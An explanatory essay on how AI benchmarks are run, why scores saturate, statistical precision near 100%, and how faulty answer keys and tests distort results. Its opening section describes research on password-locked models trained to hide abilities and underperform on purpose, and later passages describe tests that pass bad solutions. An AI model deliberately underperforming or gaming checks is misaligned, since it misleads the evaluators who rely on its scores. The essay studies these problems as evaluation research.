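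*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies the ability being tested, as a navigation aid would in a test of navigation.

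In one experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to write good programs when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An evaluator without the password would see only the weak performance and might conclude that the model couldn't program well.

The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Reinforcement learning often worked too when people could recognise good answers but had only poor ones to demonstrate.

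One demonstration could hardly have taught the model to program, so it must already have had the ability. These cases were artificial, though, and they don't show how often ordinary prompts fail to elicit abilities that ordinary models have. Fine-tuning also worked less well when the demonstrations were often wrong. Evaluators may have the same problem when a model is better at a task than anyone who could demonstrate it.

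### What should a report state?

A reader can't interpret a score without knowing how the evaluator obtained it. A useful report would state:

- **The prompts.** It should include the system prompt and any few-shot examples, along with the number of variants tried and the lowest, typical and highest scores among them.
- **The tools and harness.** It should name the versions of the model and harness, and say what the model could remember and how long its replies could be.
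- **The marking.** It should explain how the grader found the answer in the reply and what counted as correct.
- **The attempts.** It should give the number of attempts at each item and the rule for combining them. Liu and Han also recommend publishing a rerun of the same setup beside any difference between harnesses.
- **The budget.** It should give the reasoning effort, the limits on tokens and time, the cost, and how much work went into tuning for each model.

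ARC Prize reports the harness, effort setting and cost for its Astra results, but gives only one score per setting and no spread across prompt variants. The missing spread hardly matters for the 36-point gap between the harnesses at maximum effort. Without it, though, the difference between the Provider Adapter's 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum is too small to read much into.

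## What does a near-perfect score still show?

If five models all score about 98% on a test, a buyer can't use the score to choose between them. The buyer may still conclude that all five can do the job, but only if the questions represent the job and a model that succeeds once would usually succeed again.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) looked for saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks. The selection began with widely cited papers and with tests that developers used in model reports between January 2022 and November 2025. Other tests, such as multilingual ones, were added to fill gaps. The paper calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, the benchmark has only stagnated,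 and a new kind of model may still pull ahead.

Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap's standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone would produce:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the gap

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and near 0 when the gap is large. On a test of 400 questions where the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, the usual standard error of the gap is 2.3 points, so the index is about 0.05. But Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. This treats the test as if it had 20 questions, which raises the index to 0.86.

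By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. That count depends heavily on using the square root of the number of questions. When the researchers used the full number instead, the benchmarks' ranking stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The index also measures only how close the top scores are to each other. A benchmark on which five top models all scored 30% would get a high index, so scores on some of the 29 may have stalled while the benchmark was still far from solved.

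In the study, 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but when the researchers modelled many properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent associations with saturation. They suggest that developers gradually optimize their models for old tests. People may also have written the older tests for weaker models. The association with the number of questions partly results from how the index is calculated, since a larger test has a smaller standard error.

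Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public benchmarks and those with private test data, and they warn against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

The evidence that expert authorship slows saturation is a little better. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age, and several, including ARC-AGI, had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. Crowdsourced benchmarks had higher saturation rates, but they were also older. Experts probably also write harder questions, so difficulty may matter more than authorship.

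### How long do hard tests last?

Some recent tests that people designed to be very hard have lasted between six months and two years.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems from the research group Epoch AI. It had 50 problems at its launch in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later comparison in which GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems in each of two runs, and 8 different problems across both. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the test saturated.

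Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that faults found in two problems in January 2026 had affected earlier scores. In June, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That left 43 problems. Two of them are public, so scores are normally based on the other 41, and Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of those.

Scores from the old and new sets aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old set by solving 18 of 48 problems. Even if its answers to all 12 of the corrected problems had been wrongly marked as incorrect, and Epoch AI had removed none of the 18 problems it solved, its score would have been only 30 of 41, or 73%.

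Despite its score, Astra still fails to solve some maths problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had settled as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two (3%).

ARC-AGI-3 stayed difficult for an even shorter time. When ARC Prize released these puzzle games in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Six months later, Astra scored nearly perfectly with the Provider Adapter harness but not with the Standard one, so whether the test is saturated depends on the harness. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

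Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions in many subjects, came out in January 2025. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it in its Intelligence Index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original as a legacy evaluation, along with GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, which researchers used in many of the prompting studies described earlier.

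A test can leave an index without being saturated. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by noze on a company blog, reports that Astra came last on Humanity's Last Exam in OpenAI's own launch tables. Developers also stop reporting old tests. The charts for the launch of GPT-6.2 in November 2026, as listed in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, didn't include FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 or the original Humanity's Last Exam.

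### How precise is a score near 100%?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score then estimates how well the model would do on the whole pool. If the model answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of that estimate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

A score of 97% on 200 questions has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 94.6% to 99.4%.

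This approximation is inaccurate when there are very few errors. For Astra's 40 out of 41, it gives an interval from 93% to an impossible 102%. An exact calculation gives about 87% to 99.9%, so Astra's long-run failure rate on problems of the same kind could be as high as one in eight.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 maths questions, each translated into several languages to make 2,500 items. If a model can't solve a question in French, it probably can't solve it in German either, so the 2,500 items contain much less information than 2,500 separate questions would. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlated scores within each group of related questions. Clustering raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points, and tripled it on DROP, where many questions refer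 to the same passage.

Comparing two models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because both models tend to find the same questions hard. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × *r*),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. If each model has a standard error of 1.2 points and the correlation is 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 1.2 points. Without pairing, it would be 1.7.

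Asking each question several times also helps. In one of Miller's examples, a test has 198 questions, as GPQA Diamond does. The smallest difference between two models that the test could reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. Reducing the randomness in the model's answers isn't a substitute, because it changes the behavior the test is meant to measure.

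Even a large gap between scores on very small sets may be noise. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 but 55% of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch AI found that this 30-point gap wasn't statistically significant. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07. If OpenAI had trained the model on the 28 problems, one would also expect it to score higher on them than on the other 20.

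### How many questions does a comparison need?

Telling two models apart becomes harder as both get better, even if one always makes half as many errors as the other. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, and gives each model its own random set of questions. If the models' error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the number of questions each model needs is approximately

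*n* = 7.85 × [*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) + *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)] ÷ (*e*₁ − *e*₂)².

| Error rates of the two models | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | about 80 |
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |

Once errors are rare, a test needs about twice as many questions to detect each further halving of the error rate. A benchmark with 500 questions could be large enough when models fail a fifth of them and far too small a year later.

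Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed to detect a difference. In the best case, the weaker model also fails every question that the better model fails. Detecting a fall in errors from 2% to 1% would then take about 780 questions instead of 2,300, but many benchmarks have fewer than 780. In Miller's paired example, which uses less extreme scores, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

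A model with a perfect score may still fail occasionally. If its true failure rate is 1%, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So after 300 successes in a row, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. By the rule of three, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n* after *n* trials without a failure, so lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials without a failure.

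Repeating the same few tasks isn't the same as running many independent trials. If the 300 successes came from running 30 tasks ten times each, and the model either always or never succeeds on a given task, the evaluator has tested only 30 cases, and the limit is about 10%.

### Will the model succeed every time?

A score normally gives the chance that one attempt will succeed. A shop whose agent handles thousands of refunds also needs to know whether the agent would handle the same request correctly again.

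*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's policy and changes records in a database, and the grader checks the database's final state. The evaluator runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task, its estimated pass^2 for that task is 15 ÷ 28, or about 54%.

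A model that scores 95% can have a pass^8 (the chance of succeeding at a task eight times in a row) anywhere from about 66% to 95%. It is about 66% (0.95⁸) if every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, and 95% if the model always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails the rest.

If the agent fails only on certain kinds of request, the shop can learn which ones and send them to a person, but it can't do that if the failures are random.

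Real results fall between the two extremes. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt and on about 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of tasks. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about 0.03% of tasks, so most of its failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks. Kimi-K3's failures were more spread out. It succeeded on 57.4% of attempts, but all 20 times on only 17.6% of tasks.

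The two measures can also rank models differently. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts but second on succeeding all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time. Qwen might suit a programmer who can test each attempt and keep a good one, but it is a poor choice for an insurer that lets an agent change customers' records. Many of the failed attempts in the study ended normally after the agent had made valid changes, so the final message often gave no sign that anything was wrong.

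Even if an agent passes every time, its score covers only what the grader checks. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass a τ-bench task after returning a customer's item without asking for confirmation, which the policy requires.

### What can a score show about danger?

Developers also use tests to decide whether a model needs special safeguards, and for this purpose a low score can be more informative than a high one. Suppose a person needs several skills to make a weapon and lacks one of them. If the model can't supply that skill, even after testers have made a serious effort to elicit it, it can't take this person through the whole process, however good it is at the rest. A score of 98% on the skill shows only that this skill is no longer the obstacle, and the person may still fail at another step.

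Therefore, when models score near-perfectly on a test of a dangerous skill, the test can no longer rule the danger out, but it doesn't establish the danger either. Evaluators are running short of tests that can rule dangers out. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, warns of this in the title of its November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

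Low scores also need careful interpretation, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. If a model succeeds in 20% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 89%. When the goal is to rule out danger, the chance of at least one success over many attempts matters more than the average success rate, which is the reverse of the insurer's situation.

OpenAI's decisions about Astra's hacking ability follow this logic. In August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and in September it named Astra its first model at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Such a decision can err towards caution, because treating a harmless model as dangerous usually does less harm than treating a dangerous one as harmless.

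A perfect benchmark score is weak evidence of danger by itself. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but noze says the score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. If that figure is right, much of the perfect score may have depended on flaws that were already public. Finding new flaws in real software is better evidence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a more specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. OpenAI has restricted that model to approved customers.

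A threshold also depends on who would get the help and what they could do with it. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. A single score on a biology exam couldn't show both whether a model gives such actors significant help and whether it crosses that threshold.

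### The biology trial

By the summer of 2025, language models had already outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether the models also helped beginners in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly gave 77 of 153 people with little laboratory experience access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

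The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five with only the internet (6.6%). The models scored high on the proxy but had no detectable effect on whether people completed the tasks.

The trial doesn't show that the models were useless, though, because so few people finished that it could have detected only a very large effect. By the formula above, detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would have taken about 320 people in each group. On the easier cell-culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also had more people reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

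After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have helped substantially or done slight harm. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than the main outcome would have been with a larger sample.

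The records show some of the reasons for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Benchmarks of written biology questions don't measure whether a beginner can get the right answer from a model, notice a wrong one, or handle a pipette properly.

Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so the trial is poor evidence that a 2026 model would give beginners little help. To find out, researchers would need to run a larger trial with current models, and newer ones would probably be out before they finished.

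### What is a saturated test still good for?

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news. If all the leading models score near the ceiling of a test that properly measures a well-defined task, they may have mastered the task. A shop that has to sort mail into three departments, for example, doesn't need a harder test.

A saturated test can also catch regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work. Almost every failure is worth investigating, because the previous version nearly always succeeded. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a suitable method. The evaluator runs each task several times under the old and new settings, marks it as consistently solved under each setting if every run succeeds, and uses McNemar's test to compare the number of tasks that lost this status with the number that gained it.

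As in the prompt audit, comparing results task by task can reveal a loss too small to stand out in the overall score. Suppose an agent consistently solved 290 of 300 tasks before an update, and afterwards it no longer consistently solves 8 of those and has gained no new ones. The share of consistently solved tasks has fallen by less than three percentage points, but chance would produce such a lopsided result less than 1% of the time.

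Small models can still score well below the maximum on a test that frontier models have saturated. Suppose a developer compresses a model to run on a phone, and its score on a set of 1,300 school maths problems falls from 81% to 74%. That drop is more than four standard errors, even without pairing the two sets of answers by question, so the compression almost certainly made the model worse at these problems.

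Finally, a saturated test is an easy way to check the evaluation software. If a model that normally scores 97% suddenly scores 60%, the cause is more likely to be a mistake in the prompt template, the limit on reply length or the program that reads the answers than a decline in the model's ability at school maths.

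## Why do wrong answer keys matter more as models improve?

A grader may mark a response wrong because the model made a mistake or because the answer key is wrong. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the errors in the key remain, so wrong keys cause a growing share of recorded failures.

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong keys, and the grader marks every response to those 50 wrong. A model that answers 60% of the other 950 items correctly fails 380 of them, so wrong keys cause 50 of its 430 recorded failures, or 12%. The share is much higher for better models, which fail fewer of those 950.

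| Accuracy on sound items | Real failures | Failures due to wrong keys | Score | Share of failures due to wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 380 | 50 | 57% | 12% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 85.5% | 34% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 94.05% | 84% |

Someone who reads through the 99% model's failures to find its weaknesses will mostly find mistakes in the key.

The highest fair score on this benchmark is 95%, so scores leveling off just below that doesn't mean that models have stopped improving. A score above 95% would be a warning sign, because the model must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key. It may have seen the key in training or share a misconception with the person who wrote the key.

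Wrong answer keys also make good models look more alike. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 50 of them with wrong keys, and two models are marked wrong on all 50. If one model gets 99% of the other 950 items right and the other gets 98%, the first makes half as many real mistakes, an average of 9.5 instead of 19. But its recorded failures are only 14% lower, at 59.5 instead of 69.

Once people know that a benchmark has wrong answer keys, they may also dismiss real failures as noise. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to minimise wrong keys and ambiguous questions. On these "platinum" versions, the frontier models of the time still failed some simple tasks, such as elementary maths word problems. The failures also fell into patterns that nobody had identified. Such patterns are hard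 to see when five out of six recorded failures come from errors in the key.

### Keeping only the items that models fail

A common way to make a harder test is to run a current model on a large set of items and keep only those it fails. This removes most of the sound items but none with wrong keys, because the model fails all of those. Filtering the 1,000 items with the 90% model leaves 145, of which 95 are sound and 50 have wrong keys. About a third of the new test's keys are wrong, so a perfect model would score only 66%.

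In general,

odds of a wrong key after filtering = odds before ÷ share of sound items that the model fails.

A stronger filter therefore makes the problem worse. With the 99% model, 84% of the remaining items would have wrong keys. Requiring several models to fail an item has a similar effect, since each extra model removes more sound items.

Independent review can repair much of this damage. Suppose reviewers find and correct 80% of the wrong keys among the items they check. If they check all 1,000 items before the filtering, 10 wrong keys remain, and the filtered test has about 109 items, 9% of them with wrong keys. If they check only the 145 items left after filtering, they correct 40 keys. The model had probably answered 36 of those 40 items correctly, so these no longer count as hard and drop out, leaving about the same number of items and wrong keys as before. Reviewing after the filtering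 therefore gives the same result while checking about a seventh as many items.

The order of reviewing and filtering matters more if reviewers also introduce errors. Suppose they change 2% of the correct keys to wrong ones. If they review before filtering, they add 19 wrong keys, all of which pass the filter, and 23% of the final test is wrong. If they review after filtering, they add only about 2, and 11% of the test is wrong.

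An early review is still worthwhile if the team also wants to use the full set, but it doesn't replace a review of the items that the filter keeps. With both reviews and no spoiled keys, only about 2 wrong keys would remain. That assumes the second group of reviewers also finds 80% of the wrong keys, which is optimistic because an expert is more likely to miss an error that another expert has missed.

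*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that a question was included only if frontier models failed it. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, expert reviewers spent just a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check the answer's accuracy.

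FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to check the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos's summary, peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

The filter alone could account for most of the benchmark's error rate. If models failed one in ten of the sound questions that experts submitted and all of the flawed ones, an error rate of only 4% among the submissions would have risen to 29% after filtering.

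The benchmark's developers responded with their own check, which put the error rate at 18%. The rate rose to 25% when one expert's objection was enough to count a question as wrong, so much of the disagreement with FutureHouse may be about how many experts have to object. A paper that contradicts an answer key doesn't prove the key wrong, since papers can be wrong too.

### What can be wrong with an item?

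Audits of benchmarks count several kinds of fault, and each kind needs a different repair:

- The key may be wrong for the question as written. In one public FrontierMath problem, the statement contained an error, and Epoch AI found that several models had given the right answer to the misstated problem. The repair is to correct either the key or the question.
- The question may be ambiguous, like the school maths problem about a phone "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. Changing the key from two years to three wouldn't help, because the question needs rewording.
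- Several answers may be valid when the key lists only one. A customer who writes "My parcel never came and I want my money back" could reasonably go to either delivery or returns. The key should accept both, unless the shop has a rule for such cases.
- Program tests may reject correct solutions, in which case they need loosening.
- Program tests may accept bad solutions. If a task asks for code that sends refunds over £50 to the manager, and the tests only try a £20 refund, code that never consults the manager will pass. These tests need extra cases.

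Tests that accept bad solutions raise models' scores, while the other faults usually lower them.

Two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real programming problems, have tests that can reject correct code. The first task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. The second task's description covers a single bug in a mathematical function. The original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and their tests check all three, so a model that fixes only the described bug can fail.

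The software projects' own developers wrote both sets of tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

### Faults in the whole set and faults among the failures

The error rate an audit finds depends heavily on which items the reviewers examined. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and a second team checked every fault they reported. A task counted as flawed if problems with its tests or description made it extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

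OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision on it. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task. This audit also counted tests that accept incomplete solutions.

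Epoch AI reviewed its FrontierMath problems with AI assistance, and the new version corrected 135 problems across all four tiers and removed 12 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Epoch AI calls the errors "small but critical" in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

| Benchmark | Items reviewed in depth | Faulty among those | Faulty in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 59.4% | at least 16.4% of 500 |
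| SWE-bench Pro, agents' review | 286 that a filter flagged | 70% | at least 27.4% of 731 |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers' review | the same 286 | 87% | at least 34.1% of 731 |
| FrontierMath | the whole set | 42% | 42% of 350 |

The audit of SWE-bench Verified found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it examined, or 59.4%. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500-task benchmark. The true share of flawed tasks in the full benchmark could be higher, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently.

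Even so, 82 flawed tasks out of 500 were enough to make further progress hard to measure. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and if no model could pass those tasks fairly, no fair score could exceed 83.6%. The flaws remained even though three experts had independently checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks in 2024 to select the 500.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had added it. When a model passes a faulty task this way, its score reflects memorized information about the project as well as skill.

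Models can pass some of the SWE-bench Pro tasks counted as broken. If all of those tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark, were impossible to pass, no model could score above 72.6%, but the best score had already reached 80.3%. Some of the tests accept incomplete solutions, and models may have guessed or remembered the missing details in other tasks. For a benchmark like this, the simple arithmetic, which assumes that every response to a faulty item fails, would exaggerate the share of failures that the faults cause.

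FrontierMath's 42% is surprising because earlier reviews had found far fewer errors. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that experts had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20. Because the subsample was random, the low rate can't come from checking only easy cases. Changes to the set between 2024 and 2026 may explain part of the difference, but the early reviewers probably missed many errors. Specialists often need hours or days to solve one of these problems, so checking them thoroughly takes a long time.

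According to Epoch AI, all the models score higher on the corrected version, and their rankings are similar. One would expect this if the bad problems had mostly caused right answers from every model to be marked wrong.

It is still easy to overstate the effect of the corrections. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, gives GPT-5.5 about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. (The Decoder puts the new score at about 75%.) The old score corresponds to 17 of 48 problems. If all 12 corrections went in its favour, as in the extreme case for GPT-5.4 Pro, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%. The corrections could therefore explain nearly all of the rise only in this extreme case. The two scores also come from different runs, which may have used different settings.

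### How to repair a dataset

A careful repair would go like this:

1. Ask at least two experts to solve the items independently, without seeing the key. People who know the official answer may talk themselves into it.
2. If there are too many items for that, start with those where strong models disagree with the key or with each other. Add a random sample of the rest.
3. Where the solutions differ from the key, have experts decide whether the key, the question or the tests are at fault, and record the evidence.
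4. Publish the corrections as a numbered version with a list of changes, and keep the old version available.
5. Rescore the models, and compare scores only within the same version.

Items where several models contradict the key are good candidates for review. Suppose three models each answer 90% of items correctly, with independent errors. In the earlier example, all three would contradict the key on only about one of the 950 sound items. On about 36 of the 50 items with wrong keys, all three would contradict the key by answering correctly. Real models share some misconceptions, so their agreement is a reason to review an item but not to change its key.

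Correcting items automatically is harder than flagging likely errors. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), researchers labelled the errors in a subset of MMLU by hand, tracing questions to their original sources where they could. They found it difficult to use these labels to correct the rest of the benchmark automatically. Models have improved a lot since then, but Epoch AI still used human reviewers alongside them. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid but waited for a thorough human review before publishing new scores, and the final figure was 42%.

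In OpenAI's SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers examined the problem, the tests and the reference solution and formed their own opinion before seeing the results of the agents' automated review. They called more tasks broken than the agents' review did. The biggest difference was over tests that accept incomplete solutions, which the engineers chose as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

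If only the answer key or the grader was wrong, the evaluator can rescore the models by regrading their stored responses, with almost no extra work. If the question has changed, the evaluator has to run the models again, because the old responses answer a different question.

One of the two faulty Tier 4 problems of January 2026 had a grading fault, so Epoch AI regraded the earlier solutions and gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2. The other had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI reran every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected version. Leaving out the weaker models saved money and could have lowered each one's score by at most one problem in 48, or about two points. Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number so that readers can tell which scores include the fixes.

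### Why reviewers should also check the successes

Reviewing only the items that models fail takes little work, and it finds wrong keys quickly when the models are strong. But it can't find tests that accept bad solutions, because those items are scored as successes. If the tests on 10% of tasks accept any plausible attempt, a model that can really solve 60% of tasks will score 64%, and reviewing its failures won't reveal the extra four points. Correcting only the errors found among failures therefore mostly raises scores, even if some of the original scores were too high.

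It can also favour the model whose failures the reviewers read. Suppose models A and B each give a valid answer that the key doesn't list on 20 of 1,000 items, but not on the same 20. If the reviewers read only A's failures and add A's answers to the key, A's score rises by two percentage points while B's stays the same. The comparison would then be unfair even though every published change was correct. The reviewers should read both models' failures, preferably without knowing which model wrote which answer.

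Checking a random sample of the successes would give an estimate of how many of those tasks are faulty. For SWE-bench Verified, the evaluators could draw 60 of the 362 tasks that the audit left out. If 3 of the 60 were faulty, the best estimate for the 362 would be 5%, or about 18 faulty tasks. That would raise the total from 82 to about 100 and the rate for the whole benchmark from 16.4% to about 20%. The estimate would be rough because the sample is small, and the 95% interval would be about 4 to 50 faulty tasks among the 362.

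## How can a dataset stay difficult for longer?

Correcting a benchmark's answer keys usually raises models' scores, so a repaired benchmark may saturate sooner. It then needs harder items, and the difficulty has to come from the skill the test is meant to measure. A shop could make its refund test harder by writing cases in which several rules interact. Describing the cases in garbled English would also lower scores, but without testing judgement about refunds.

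A low score doesn't guarantee that a test can still detect progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports scores on several versions of HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the version for clinicians rose from 46.2 to 60.5, after an adjustment for the length of the replies, while the score on HealthBench Hard went from 34.7 to 33.1. The models may not have improved at whatever the Hard version measures, but OpenAI found that gains on the clinicians' version predicted gains on its other tests much better than gains on the older versions did.

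### Where difficulty can come from

**Expert-written questions** take specialists a lot of time to write and check, but a benchmark built from them may saturate more slowly. The answer format seems to matter less, since Akhtar and colleagues found that closed-ended questions, such as multiple choice, had limited impact on saturation. An expert can easily write a question that is hard only because the answer is in a paper few people have read. Such a question tests memory or searching, so it is suitable only if the evaluator wants to measure those.

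**Longer tasks** can be difficult even when every step is easy. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one slip ruins the result, it will finish 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. The added difficulty is staying reliable through a long job, which many users care about. Some tasks only look long, though. METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. It prefers tasks like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Long tasks cost more to run, and much more if the evaluator also pays people to do them.

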